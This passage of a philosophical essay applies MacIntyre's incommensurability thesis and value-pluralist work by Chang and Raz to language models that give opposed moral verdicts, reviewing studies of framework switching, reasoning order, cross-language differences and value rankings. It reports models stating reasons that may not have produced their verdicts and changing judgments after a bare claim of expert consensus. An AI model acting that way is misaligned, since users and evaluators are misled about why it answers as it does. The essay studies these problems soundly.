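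Davidson thought all interpretation works like this. We cannot work out what people mean unless we assume they are right about most matters. If we could not translate anything they said, we would have no reason to think they were speaking a language. Translating them successfully means finding a great deal of agreement. The egalitarian and the defender of free contracts can disagree about private practice only if they agree about what doctors, fees and laws are.

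MacIntyre answered this argument several times, and Cooper follows the answers in detail. MacIntyre's most developed answer concerns people who learn another community's language as a child would, by living in it, and so acquire a "second first language". They can understand things in each language that nobody can yet say in the other. Some of them later invent ways to say these things, as Aquinas did with Aristotle and Augustine, so what can't be translated at one time may be translatable later.

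*More about MacIntyre* (2006) retells MacIntyre's example of a person in Ireland in 1700 who is at home among both the native Irish and the English landowners. One town is called Doire Colmcille in Irish, after a saint, and Londonderry in English, after the city whose merchants settled it. The two communities also have different ideas of what makes a claim to land just. This person understands both communities perfectly well but has no neutral standard for deciding whose land it is.

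That seems a good answer to Davidson. Rivals must share many beliefs in order to disagree, but those beliefs could all be about doctors, fees and laws, with none about how to rank equality against liberty. Fuller, in *Incommensurability*, describes MacIntyre as arguing against Davidson that incommensurability exists, and against relativists that there are rational ways to overcome it.

Davidson's argument is a stronger objection to the condition about different concepts. He concludes that when others think differently from us, no evidence can force us to attribute the difference to their beliefs rather than their concepts. We could equally say that the egalitarian and the defender of free contracts have different concepts of justice or that they share one concept and disagree about which arrangements are just. If nothing settles which description is correct, a diagnosis should not depend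 on which one we choose.

### Stout on unnoticed agreement

In *Ethics After Babel* (1988), Jeffrey Stout used Davidson's ideas to criticise MacIntyre's picture of modern society. He argued that people in liberal societies agree about a great many moral matters, such as that slavery is wrong, but that this agreement goes unnoticed because it consists of platitudes nobody debates. On his view, any two sides have common ground, so no disagreement is hopeless from the start, and people who lack a moral concept can adopt it from their opponents.

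MacIntyre's case of the bus driver suggests a reply, since people can agree on both of the doctor's duties and still not know which comes first. Quirk develops a similar reply on MacIntyre's behalf in *Stout on Relativism, Liberalism, and Communitarianism*. Suppose all parties accept that one may not do evil to promote good. If somebody cites this principle against a terrorist attack on an unjust regime, it is too general to settle the dispute, because the attackers can answer that killing people who passively support tyranny is not evil.

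According to Quirk, it would help if the two sides agreed on more specific principles, for example that a military strategy is unjust if it depends on systematically harming civilians. It would also help if they shared a skill of judgment, which lets people agree about a case without citing any principle. Where they have neither, Quirk accepts that their moral vocabularies are incommensurable.

Stout's argument still matters for diagnosing a particular conflict, because the agreement that would settle it may be something neither side has thought worth mentioning, and may appear only in their judgments about cases. For example, the egalitarian and the defender of free contracts might both think an ambulance crew should take the most badly injured person first, whatever the others offer to pay. Neither has stated a principle that ranks need above money, but they can reason from this shared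 judgment. A tester who looked only at their initial arguments would miss it.

### Three kinds of incommensurability

Davidson and MacIntyre were partly talking about different kinds of incommensurability. In "Three Kinds of Incommensurability" (1989), the philosopher David Wong distinguished failure of translation, rival premises, and the lack of a common basis for evaluation.

Translation fails when one language cannot express what people say in another. A reviewer of MacIntyre in The New York Review of Books gives the example of the ancient Greeks, who had no exact equivalent of the Christian idea of the will. Two sides have rival premises when they understand each other but justify their conclusions from different starting points. They have no common way to evaluate their views when nobody can show, on grounds both accept, that one is better than the other.

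Any of these can occur without the others. The astronomers had rival premises, but those who believed in a moving Earth could eventually show their opponents that they had the better account. People may also understand each other easily and still have no common way to evaluate their views. Wong's *Comparative Philosophy*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contrasts modern science, which aims at prediction and control, with Daoist and Confucian thought, which aims at attunement. Attunement means finding one's place in the order of the world. A reader can see the appeal of both aims. Science has been far more successful at control, but people who care about attunement may reply that modern societies have failed miserably at what matters.

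Davidson's argument is about translation, but the debates in *After Virtue* take place in plain English between people who understand one another. MacIntyre claims that these people hold rival premises and share no standard for evaluating them. Premises are incommensurable only if both conditions hold.

Wong also points out that people can share a value and disagree about its importance. Most Americans believe in honouring their parents. Confucians share the belief but have made the duty far stricter, requiring people to keep their bodies intact out of gratitude to the parents who gave them life. Both sides use much the same moral concept but may still have no shared standard for deciding how much it should weigh. Different concepts are therefore neither sufficient for incommensurability, as the drowning child shows, nor necessary for it. They are best treated as a sign that a shared standard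 may be missing, and the diagnosis depends on whether either side has a reason that the other must accept.

### A speaker without a tradition

A language model has no moral tradition of its own. It learned to write about morality from the texts of Aristotelians, Kantians, utilitarians and their opponents, without taking part in the lives they wrote about. It therefore looks like an extreme case of the speaker MacIntyre described, who has fragments of many moral vocabularies but none of the practices behind them. This resemblance suggests that a model's answers may rest on incommensurable premises, but it doesn't establish that any two of them do.

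Consistency and validity are properties of arguments, so a tester can check them in the same way whether a person or a model produced the argument, though this doesn't show whether the argument led the model to its verdict. The search for a compelling reason has to change, because MacIntyre asks what each side must accept by its own standards, and a model that defends equal chances in one session and free contracts in the next is not reliably on either side. If the tester asks the model whether a reason is compelling, its replies may vary as much as its verdicts did, so it makes more sense to ask what people who hold each premise would have to accept.

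MacIntyre's account of how a tradition overcomes a crisis applies less well to language models. It requires people who care whether their view is failing and who can remember how they came to hold it. A developer can change a model's verdicts by retraining it, but *MacIntyre narrative rationality and faith* explains that a change of belief is not progress unless it has a direction. The adherents of a tradition supply that direction by setting goals for their enquiry. For a model, the developers and users would have to set the goals.

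The closest human counterpart to the model may be the person in Ireland in 1700 who can speak for both communities. Wong's encyclopedia entry says that when such people can't resolve a conflict, they can report that a claim seems justified to one community and not to the other. A model could likewise answer the question about private practice by saying which verdict follows from the premise of equal chances and which from the premise of freedom of contract.

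## The view that plural values can be weighed without a common scale

A hospital board must decide what its private patients may pay for. The chair believes that everyone should have an equal chance of treatment and that people should be free to make contracts. She votes to let private patients buy nicer rooms but not earlier operations. Most people would call this sensible and wouldn't accuse her of contradicting herself or of repeating fragments of two lost traditions. Value pluralists, who think that there are several basic values and no single value underlying them all, would agree.

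In MacIntyre's debates, a premise such as "Forbid whatever spoils equal chances" is decisive, because together with the facts it implies a verdict. The chair's premises are contributory, meaning that each adds some weight to one side. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (Yaacov, 2025) recommends treating moral reasons this way. Like prima facie obligations, contributory reasons can conflict without contradiction, so the chair can believe both that spoiling equal chances counts against an arrangement and that being a free contract counts in its favour.

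But the two arguments are then no longer valid, because their premises don't imply anything about what to allow until somebody judges which reason weighs more in this case. Pluralists need to explain how that judgment is made. Yaacov compares it to a boxing match decided on points instead of by knockout, but boxing judges have a scoring system, whereas pluralists say values can be weighed without a common scale.

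### Three claims that share a word

Pluralists often call values incommensurable, and they seldom mean what MacIntyre meant. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, separates the word's use for clashing conceptual schemes from six further uses in the theory of value. Three claims are especially easy to confuse:

- Two values have no common unit if no scale measures both, so that nobody can say how many times more one is worth than the other.
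- Two options are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good.
- Two moral premises lack a shared standard if nothing acceptable from both sides settles which of them prevails.

(Chang keeps "incommensurable" for the lack of a unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses it for options of which neither is better and which are not equally good.)

Options can be easy to compare even when the values at stake have no common unit. Nobody can say how many kept lunch appointments a child's life is worth, but saving a drowning child is still better than keeping the appointment. As Chang points out, we can rank things by importance without measuring the distance between them. But without a common unit we can't do arithmetic with values, so a government deciding whether safety equipment is worth its price cannot subtract the cost from the lives saved.

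Premises can also lack a shared standard even when nobody finds the options incomparable. The egalitarian is sure that a ban on private practice is better than no ban, and the defender of free contracts is sure that it is worse. Each might even measure laws on a scale of their own, if one counted the people a law treats equally and the other counted the contracts it permits. Conversely, two friends who agree about all of morality may both find a career in law and a career in music incomparable.

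Chang adds that one option can be better than another only in some respect, which she calls a covering consideration. A ban on private practice is better with respect to equal access and worse with respect to freedom. Even the claim that human life matters more than a good meal depends on what is at stake. An emergency room doctor could save lives for twenty hours a day. If she stops after sixteen and has a decent dinner, she has not misjudged the value of life, because what matters in her choice is a balance among several values.

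This seems right, but MacIntyre's problem can still arise. The egalitarian and the defender of free contracts may disagree about what matters in the choice, and Chang's account doesn't include a way to settle that disagreement.

### The small-improvement argument

Philosophers use the small-improvement argument to rule out equal value as the explanation when neither of two options seems better. Joseph Raz's example, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a choice between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Let A be the legal career, B the musical one, and A+ the same legal career with a slightly higher salary.

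1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B.
5. So A and B are not equally good (from 2, 3 and 4).
6. So A is neither better than B, nor worse, nor equally good (from 1 and 5).

When two options are equally good, a small improvement to one makes it the better option. If a shop sells two identical clarinets at the same price and then takes a pound off one, that one becomes the better buy. But a slightly higher salary doesn't settle whether to be a lawyer or a musician.

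The argument also works for moral choices. Suppose a hospital can spend a donation on hip operations or on a hospice, and its board, knowing all the facts, thinks neither use is better. The surgeons then find they can do one more operation for the same money. If the board still doesn't think the operations are better, it didn't regard the two uses as equally good.

Other supposed signs of incomparability are less reliable. One is regret, which Williams thought a doctor might reasonably feel after betraying a patient's confidence. But people can also feel regret when they can compare the options, since someone who clearly prefers vanilla ice cream may still miss the chocolate. Another is a refusal to compare. People feel insulted when offered money to leave their spouse for a month, and Raz takes this to show that they consider companionship and money incomparable. Chang replies that people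 who would not sell a friendship for money would happily give up money for one, which suggests that they firmly rank friendship above money.

### Four explanations

Philosophers disagree about what explains the small-improvement pattern. Some say that either one career is better, which makes line 1 false, or the two are exactly equal, which makes line 3 false, and that we just don't know which. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, replies with Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother. Wang says the choice would have remained hard even if the student could have predicted exactly what each option would achieve. But this rules out only ignorance about consequences, and the student might still not have known how much those consequences mattered.

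Others blame vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't settle the matter. If "better than" has borderline cases too, it may be neither true nor false that the legal career is better, and then lines 1 and 3 are not definitely true. John Broome argued that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability, but he relied on a principle that several philosophers have found counterexamples to. A simpler argument for the vagueness explanation is that everyone already accepts that words can be vague, so we need not believe in anything new.

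Chang accepts line 6 but denies that comparison has failed. She thinks that two options can be on a par, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She considers a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, gets slightly less creative at each step, and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. We can compare Mozart with the last sculptor. Chang thinks that a small difference in one respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so we can also compare Mozart with each earlier sculptor, back to Michelangelo.

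Her principle resembles the claim that removing one grain of sand never stops a heap from being a heap, which leads to absurdity if we apply it often enough. People who favour vagueness can say that the series passes through borderline cases.

The remaining possibility is that the careers stand in no positive relation, which is what Chang means by "incomparable". Many philosophers think nobody could then justify choosing one over the other.

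An adviser's answer should depend on which explanation is correct. If two options are on a par, the adviser can recommend either. If the problem is ignorance, the adviser should say that nobody knows which is better. If the problem is vagueness, which choice is justified may also be vague.

None of this shows whether anyone's moral premises are incommensurable. The small-improvement argument is about options, and the pattern can appear when only one value is involved. Chang mentions the suggestion that even pleasure has distinct aspects, such as the sharp thrill of good news and the slow enjoyment of an afternoon on the beach. Someone who cared only about pleasure might find these incomparable. The pattern can also be absent when two people's premises are incommensurable. The egalitarian and the defender of free contracts each know which law they prefer, and a slight improvement to the other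 law would not make either hesitate.

### Choosing without a strongest reason

Raz thought that people constantly choose between options when the reasons for neither are stronger. In *Incommensurability and agency* (1999), he argued that reasons therefore cannot fully explain what people want. Times Higher Education's *Charity or char*, a review of his work, gives the example of someone who gets a modest pay rise and can either give more to charity or hire a cleaner. Both options are rationally "eligible", and the person simply decides. Two people in the same circumstances could decide differently, and both would be rational.

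This extends the defence of harmless variation beyond cases where the options are equally good, like the two drowning people. A model may suggest the hospice on Monday and more hip operations on Tuesday, so long as it presents each as one of the good choices. The defence still does not cover a model that answers both "forbid it" and "allow it".

Varying advice can do harm even when every piece of it is reasonable. Suppose a model suggests music over law, and the user turns down a job at a law firm. A slightly worse legal job then comes up, and in a new session the model suggests law over music. A user who follows both suggestions ends up with a worse job than the one they turned down. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Broome answers that people may change their minds if they repudiate the earlier choice, and that only endorsing both choices at once is puzzling. But a new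 session with a model usually contains no record of an earlier choice to repudiate.

### Pluralism in work on AI

*A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models*, which Julia Haas and colleagues published in *Nature* in February 2026, examines how to test whether models give morally appropriate answers for morally relevant reasons. UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of one co-author's university, describes what Haas and colleagues call the problem of pluralism. Morality can "vary substantially across domains and cultures", so testers may need separate evaluations for different cultures. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the problem differently, saying that models answer from several moral perspectives, which may be incompatible, rather than from one stable standpoint.

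A model could give different answers in two countries and still give every user within each country the same one. Cultural variety doesn't justify giving a single user both answers. Haas and colleagues also want models to respond to morally relevant features and ignore the rest. For example, lying to your spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference to whether the lie is acceptable.

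Consistency still matters under pluralism. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) doubt that a definitive answer key can exist when reasonable people hold different moral views, and propose judging models by their reasonableness and consistency instead. One method scores how well a model identifies and weighs moral considerations by comparing it with an ethicist. Libert and colleagues object that this still relies on a human answer key.

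Yaacov criticises systems that consult several moral theories and then use only one to decide each case. In Yaacov's example, a robot is caring for Mr Johnson, who has severe cognitive impairment and is fighting off treatment he needs. Concern for outcomes favours sedating him at once, respect for his autonomy is a reason not to use force, and kindness rules out harsh restraint. The robot gives him a minimal dose, guides him gently and reassures him. An answer that mentions harm, autonomy and kindness may therefore express a single act of weighing rather than three rival arguments.

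Wang asks what agents built to optimise can do with incomparable options. Decision theorists usually assume completeness, which means that for any two options, either one is better or they are equal. Incomparable options violate this assumption, and an agent that adds up weighted scores cannot represent them, because any two totals are either equal or unequal. Engineers can instead have the agent list every option that cannot be improved in one respect without a loss in another. But that list could include both preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, even though the choice between them is easy.

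Wang suggests giving an agent several sets of weights, each a permissible way of trading one value against another. If every set favours the same option, the agent prefers it. If they disagree, the choice is hard. Here is how that might work for the hospital's donation, with invented scores for health and dignity:

| Option | Health | Dignity | Total if health counts 60% and dignity 40% | Total if health counts 40% and dignity 60% |
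|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip operations | 8 | 4 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Hip operations, slightly improved | 9 | 4 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Hospice | 4 | 8 | 5.6 | 6.4 |

The operations rank higher under one set of weights, and the hospice ranks higher under the other. Raising the operations' health score from 8 to 9 doesn't change that, so the example has the small-improvement pattern. Raising it to 11 would make the operations rank higher under both.

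Somebody has to decide which sets of weights are permissible. Wang imagines experts who agree on this but still find the choice hard, so they share a standard even though their options are incomparable. But there might be no set of weights that both the egalitarian and the defender of free contracts would accept. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) had already applied Chang's idea of parity to groups of people with different interests and unequal power, and concluded that weighing values in such groups is political.

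Wang treats language models separately because a model asked about the donation is predicting text, not choosing how to spend the money. It can write that the choice is hard. But if it recommends the hospice half the time, that could reflect equality, uncertainty or incomparability, and Wang argues that choices alone cannot show which.

### Is weighing arbitrary?

MacIntyre would probably say that the chair of the hospital board was deceiving herself. This is a reconstruction from *After Virtue*, which argues that people without compelling reasons seem to have made an arbitrary decision. Suppose we ask the chair why equality outweighed freedom in the case of earlier operations. She may state a principle, such as "need comes before choice when someone's health is at stake". Then she has a standard after all, and the defender of free contracts can reject it. Or she may say that equality just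 seemed weightier, but someone who had voted the other way could say the same about freedom. The word "weightier" suggests that she read the result off a scale, but there was no scale, and the word only repeats her verdict.

The pluralist can reply that judgments may be constrained by reasons without following a formula. An examiner marking history essays cannot state a rule that takes her from an essay to a mark, and a colleague might give the same essay three marks more. But she can't give a blank page top marks, and she has to reconsider if somebody shows her a paragraph she overlooked. Similarly, the chair would have to reconsider her vote if she learned that operating earlier on paying patients delayed nobody else's operation. If she would not, we could fairly accuse her of being arbitrary. Yaacov also limits which weighings are acceptable. For example, none may lead us to let a million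 people die when sacrificing one would save them.

This is a good answer to the charge that all weighing without a formula is arbitrary, but it is less convincing as a reply to MacIntyre's point about private practice. Examiners can correct one another because they have trained together and largely agree about what makes a good essay. MacIntyre could accept everything the pluralist says about them and still ask whether the egalitarian and the defender of free contracts share any comparable training or agreement.

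There are also choices that reasons don't settle, as Raz and Chang both accept. Chang thinks that when options are on a par, people can create a reason by committing to one of them. A board that commits to the hospice then has a reason to finish it, even if funding the operations would have been just as defensible. A model that suggests the hospice in one session and the operations in the next has made no such commitment, and a board that followed each suggestion in turn could leave the hospice unfinished.

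## Whether opposed verdicts rest on different moral premises

A model may give opposed verdicts because it started from different moral premises or because it applied one premise to different beliefs about the facts. We can't tell which from the verdicts alone, so we have to read the reasons the model gave. Several research groups have now done this on a large scale.

Most of them sort reasons into moral frameworks, such as utilitarianism or deontology. Each framework groups a family of premises under one theory, so answers that rest on rival premises can get the same label. For example, a deontologist could defend both of the rules that conflict for the bus driver's doctor, to keep confidences and to prevent harm.

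### Frameworks that change within one answer

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, tracked the moral frameworks models used over the course of a single answer. They gave 1,200 short cases to OpenAI's GPT-5 and to two models that anyone can download, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. In some cases the models had to choose the better of two actions, in others they had to make a yes-or-no judgment, such as whether an excuse is reasonable, and in the rest they had to rate how good or bad an act is on a five-point scale. They had to reason in four steps: identify the moral issue, consider intentions and context, look at it from several perspectives, and reach a judgment.

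Another language model, the scorer, then read each step and divided 100 points among five frameworks: deontology, virtue ethics, utilitarianism, contractualism (which asks whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind an act) and contractarianism (which asks what rules self-interested people would agree to in a bargain). The framework with the most points counted as dominant. A framework switch is a change in the dominant framework from one step to the next.

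Depending on the model, the framework switched in 55.4 to 57.7 per cent of transitions, and only 16.4 to 17.8 per cent of answers kept one framework through all four steps. The models still switched less often than they would by chance. A model that picked one of five frameworks at random for each step would switch in 80 per cent of transitions and keep the same framework throughout in 0.8 per cent of answers. This comparison is a little generous to the models, because contractarianism hardly ever dominates, but even with only three frameworks, chance would give 67 per cent and 3.7 per cent.

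Many of the switches are also slight. The dominant framework got 30 points or fewer in nearly half of all steps, and more than 50 in only 8.1 per cent. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5 judges whether someone has a reasonable excuse for not picking up the towels from the bathroom floor, and finds the excuse reasonable because there are no towels there. Deontology leads the first step with 35 points, utilitarianism leads the second by 30 to 25, contractualism leads the third, and deontology leads the last by 5 points. The dominant framework therefore changes from each step to the next, although the reasoning consists only of a few sensible remarks about honesty and helpfulness.

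Ties also make the counts less reliable. The paper lists an answer about fetching someone chocolate as unstable, but all five frameworks got 20 points in its second step, so only a tie-breaking rule could make one of them dominant there. The paper lists an answer about an unpaid utility bill as stable, although deontology and utilitarianism tied in three of its four steps.

Huang and colleagues had three people divide the points for a sample of steps, and report an average similarity of 0.859 to the scorer's divisions, where 1 means identical proportions. We can't conclude from this that people and the scorer agree about which framework gets the most points, because someone who gave every framework 20 points would score 0.90 on the same measure against the first step of the towel answer.

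### One framework or several

Huang and colleagues cite *After Virtue* for the hypothesis that a model reasons better if it keeps to one framework. They tested this on six OpenAI models with 100 cases. The models could draw on any framework in half of the conditions and had to use one that the researchers chose in the other half. The table gives the share of answers that matched the expected one.

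| | Free choice of framework | One framework imposed |
|---|---|---|
| Structured steps | 60.8% | 53.4% |
| No structured steps | 53.8% | 54.0% |

Letting models choose their own framework gave better answers than imposing one, but only when they also reasoned in structured steps, so mixing frameworks is not enough by itself. The figures for an imposed framework are averages over all five frameworks, including contractarianism, which models rarely use unless told to, so the best single framework might do as well as a free choice.

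The experiment counted a model's answer as right when it matched the one recorded in the collections of cases, and a utilitarian who applied utilitarianism perfectly would sometimes disagree with those recorded answers. The results suggest that a mixture of considerations comes closer to them than a single theory does on average, as pluralists would expect.

MacIntyre can also accept the result, because his diagnosis concerns opposed verdicts. Each answer in this experiment gives only one verdict, so a switch within an answer may just be part of weighing the case.

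### The scorer and the human readers

If a model switched from duties to consequences for no reason, its answer would look more like a collection of fragments than like weighing. Huang and colleagues therefore had the scorer judge whether each switch was logically justified. The average score was about 0.19 out of 1. Three human annotators, who made 90 judgments in total, accepted 94.4 per cent of the switches they saw.

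The way the researchers calculated the score explains part of this. If the scorer considered a switch justified, its score was the scorer's confidence in that judgment, such as 0.85. An unjustified switch got 0, and an answer with no switches got 1. GPT-5 averaged 0.188. Since 17.8 per cent of its answers had no switches, those answers contributed 0.178 of that average, and the rest averaged about 0.01. The scorer therefore rejected nearly every switch, and GPT-5's average mostly reflects how many of its answers had none.

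The disagreement between the scorer and the annotators was real, and it probably arose because they interpreted the question differently. The scorer's instructions asked whether a transition was "logically justified" without explaining the phrase. The annotators had extra guidance, and the paper describes a justified transition as one where the reasoning moves naturally from one consideration to another. In one case, somebody twice told their boyfriend to shut up during a game of Monopoly. The model first says that the speaker meant no harm, then that the words hurt the boyfriend. The second remark doesn't follow from the first, but both belong in the answer.

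The annotators' reading seems better for our purposes, though 90 judgments is a small sample. They also rated answers with many switches no less coherent than answers with none. These ratings may not mean much, since they gave 35 of the 90 answers a score of exactly 80.

### Reasons before and after a verdict

In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) compared the reasons models gave across their answers. They wrote 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose whom to save. A judge model sorted the reasons into 16 types. Eight were consequentialist, such as saving the most lives or the people with the longest left to live, and eight were deontological, such as treating everyone equally or protecting the vulnerable.

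The models had to either reason step by step before deciding or decide first and explain afterwards. When they reasoned first, about 53 per cent of their reasons were consequentialist and 47 per cent deontological, compared with about 62 and 38 per cent when they explained afterwards. On these averages, the step-by-step reasoning was more deontological than the later explanations but still slightly more consequentialist than deontological, although the paper describes it as favouring deontology.

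The order changed the verdicts too. On a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group, the models scored 0.792 when they reasoned first and 0.641 when they decided first. So they saved more people when they gave a larger share of deontological reasons, the opposite of what the labels suggest. This is probably because valuing every life equally is a good reason to save five people rather than one. Samway and colleagues count equality as a deontological reason, and the models that appealed to it most also tended to save the larger group. Rival frameworks can therefore support the same verdict.

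Every model also gave more consequentialist reasons when the groups differed in size than when they were equal. This isn't a sign of rival premises, because people who want to save as many lives as possible can't use that aim to choose when there is one person on each side, and may then turn to fairness.

### Different verdicts with similar reasons

Comparing answers across languages is one way to look for the opposite pattern, in which verdicts change but frameworks don't. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) put moral cases to 13 models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, and found that the verdicts differed substantially between languages. They then used another model to score the explanations of the model that did best, Qwen-3.5-27B, for ten frameworks. Utilitarianism was the most prominent framework in every language except Hindi, where deontology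 was.

This counts against reading every conflict as a conflict of premises. If a model condemns an act in Russian and approves of it in Spanish, and both answers add up harms and benefits, they may well have estimated the harms differently or misread the story. An outsider could then hope to find the mistake. (Two utilitarian answers can still have different premises, for example if they disagree about whose welfare counts.)

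Another sign of error appears in the cases for which Farid and colleagues used judgments collected separately from speakers of each language. If the models had a distinct moral outlook in Hindi, we might expect it to resemble that of Hindi speakers. But the models' agreement with speakers was only 0.32 in Hindi, compared with 0.75 in English, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The Hindi answers may rest on different premises more often than answers in other languages, but if so, those premises do not lead to Hindi speakers' verdicts.

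The evidence about frameworks is still indirect. It comes from one model, and Farid and colleagues report how prominent each framework was across all the answers in a language. Suppose a model gave utilitarian reasons for half of the cases in Russian and half in Spanish. The totals would match even if the two halves had no cases in common. Similar totals make a common framework more likely, but they don't establish that any particular pair of opposed verdicts shares one.

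### Whether the stated reasons produce the verdict

So far we have taken the models' reasons at face value. But a stated reason may be unfaithful, meaning that it had no part in producing the verdict. This is a particular concern when the model gave the verdict first.

Reasons that a model gives before its verdict may also be unfaithful. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) suggests that high-minded moral language may be a surface effect of training rather than a reflection of underlying beliefs. Models can also produce moral arguments on request. When Huang and colleagues told their three models to reason from a given framework, that framework was the dominant one in 94 to 100 per cent of answers. A utilitarian argument is therefore weak evidence that a model has a utilitarian premise.

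Huang and colleagues also tried to change the judgments of Llama and Qwen. In 40 attempts they claimed that ethicists from Harvard, Oxford and Stanford had reached a consensus on the case, and in 39 of them the model reported that its judgment had changed, at least in part. Deferring to experts can be sensible, but if a premise about duty or welfare had really produced the judgment, we would expect it to be harder to change with a message that contained hardly any argument.

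Other results suggest that reasoning before the verdict has some influence. Samway and colleagues found that the reasons models gave beforehand tracked their choices more closely than did the explanations they gave afterwards. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) varied the language of a story separately from the language in which nine models wrote their reasoning. The language of the reasoning accounted for 1.6 to 2 times as much of the variation in verdicts as the language of the story, which would be unlikely if the reasoning had no effect. Still, this doesn't show that the argument itself changed the verdicts, since writing in a particular language, such as Hindi, may affect a verdict in ways unrelated to the premises.

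One reply is that none of this matters to MacIntyre's diagnosis, which is about public argument. We can check the furious schoolmaster's multiplication without asking why he shouted. Similarly, we can read an argument about private practice and check whether it is valid and whether its premise shares a standard with a rival premise. The doctor who asks about the bus driver also has only the text to go on. Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025), in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, also treat reasons as considerations stated in the text, not as hidden causes. They found that eight models broadly agreed in their judgments on classic dilemmas but gave different reasons.

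The reply works only for claims about the text. Even if every stated reason is unfaithful, we can say that two answers offer the doctor rival arguments, and ask whether anything both sides accept decides between them. But we cannot conclude that the model reached opposed verdicts because it switched premises, or assume that training it to argue from equality every time would make its verdicts consistent.

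The objection also weakens the case for ordinary error. If stated reasons don't reveal what produced a verdict, the similar frameworks that Farid and colleagues found don't show that the Russian and Spanish verdicts had a common source. The objection doesn't affect the finding that verdicts differ between languages, because that finding doesn't depend on the stated reasons.

### The missing comparison

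The obvious way to test whether opposed verdicts rest on different premises is to compare the premises behind opposed verdicts on the same case. A short search found no study that does this, though one may exist.

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) comes closest to testing whether opposed verdicts rest on different moral premises. Models from five families judged the same scenarios with and without extended thinking, three times in each mode, and named the moral framework they were using. The majority verdict changed between modes in 1 per cent of scenarios for Claude and Gemini and in as many as 9 per cent for Qwen3.5-397B. In every family, the framework changed more often than the verdict. For GPT-5.5, the verdict changed in 6 per cent of scenarios and the framework in 11 per cent.

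It follows that in at least 5 per cent of scenarios GPT-5.5 changed its framework and kept its verdict. But the two totals leave open what happened in the scenarios where the verdict changed. Out of every 100 scenarios, the numbers could lie anywhere between these extremes:

| What changed | If the framework changed whenever the verdict did | If the framework never changed when the verdict did |
|---|---|---|
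| Verdict and framework | 6 | 0 |
| Verdict only | 0 | 6 |
| Framework only | 5 | 11 |
| Neither | 89 | 83 |

The first column would suggest that GPT-5.5's opposed verdicts tend to come with rival premises, and the second that they don't. The researchers could find out which is closer to the truth just by matching the two changes scenario by scenario.

Other researchers have also collected suitable answers. Samway and colleagues took five answers from most models for each dilemma. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used 1,618 real dilemmas from an online advice forum. For each dilemma, they asked models for as many verdicts as people had given, each with a written reason. They were comparing models with people, so they pooled the values that each group mentioned. Each group's ten most common values made up 81.6 per cent of mentions for models and 35.2 per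 cent for people.

With such a narrow range of values, two opposed answers from a model will often mention the same one, but they may still have different premises. For example, if someone asks a model whether a woman may refuse to lend her brother money, one answer might appeal to her autonomy and the other to his.

People can argue well for opposed verdicts on the same case. For *MoReBench* (2025), a test of how models reason about moral dilemmas, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote more than 23,000 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 cases. Each criterion covers one point, such as whether the answer mentions a certain risk, and is weighted by importance. To check that the criteria didn't favour one side, experts wrote arguments for opposite conclusions on 30 of the cases. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55, a difference chance could easily explain.

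Models are relatively weak at explaining how different considerations bear on one another, which is what a comparison of premises would need most. On average, their reasoning in *MoReBench* met only about 48 per cent of the criteria for this, compared with about 81 per cent of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice. An answer may mention the patient's confidentiality and the children's safety and then conclude that the doctor should warn the school, without saying why safety matters more here. Anyone comparing its premises with those of the opposite answer would first have to work out the missing premise.

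## Whether a single ranking of values lies behind a model's choices

A model might consistently put the children's safety before the patient's confidentiality without explaining why. It would then have a standard for settling the doctor's conflict, even if it couldn't justify that standard. Researchers look for such standards by having models choose between many pairs of options and checking whether a single ranking explains the choices.

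If a model with a stable ranking of values gives two conflicting answers, one is probably a mistake, and a developer can identify it as the answer that departs from the ranking. Without a stable ranking, the developer can't tell from the model's choices alone which answer to keep. But a ranking would not give people who hold rival premises a shared standard, just as the person who settled on equality at twenty did not have one.

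A good adviser may also rank values differently from case to case, as the chair of the hospital board did with earlier operations and nicer rooms. Inconsistency is therefore easier to show within a fixed set of options than across cases.

### Transitivity and completeness

Transitivity means that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. Completeness means that any two options can be compared. If a model's judgments about a finite set of options have both properties, we can give every option a score so that higher-ranked options score higher.

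Suppose a hospital must do one of three things, and a model judges them in pairs:

- Breaking a patient's confidence is worse than restricting a contract.
- Restricting a contract is worse than treating patients unequally.
- Treating patients unequally is worse than breaking a patient's confidence.

The model could give a sensible argument for each judgment, but no set of wrongness scores fits all three. The judgments form a cycle because the first two together imply that breaking a confidence scores higher than unequal treatment, while the third implies that it scores lower.

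If a hospital relied on these judgments to find the least bad option, its result would depend on which pair it compared first. If it starts with breaking a confidence and restricting a contract, it judges restricting the contract the lesser wrong, then compares that with unequal treatment and ends up treating patients unequally. If it starts with restricting a contract and unequal treatment, it ends up breaking a confidence.

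Choices can also be incomplete without forming a cycle, as with the two careers in the small-improvement argument. If a tester makes the model pick one option from every pair, the results will show cycles but not gaps in the ranking.

### Seven principles in one order

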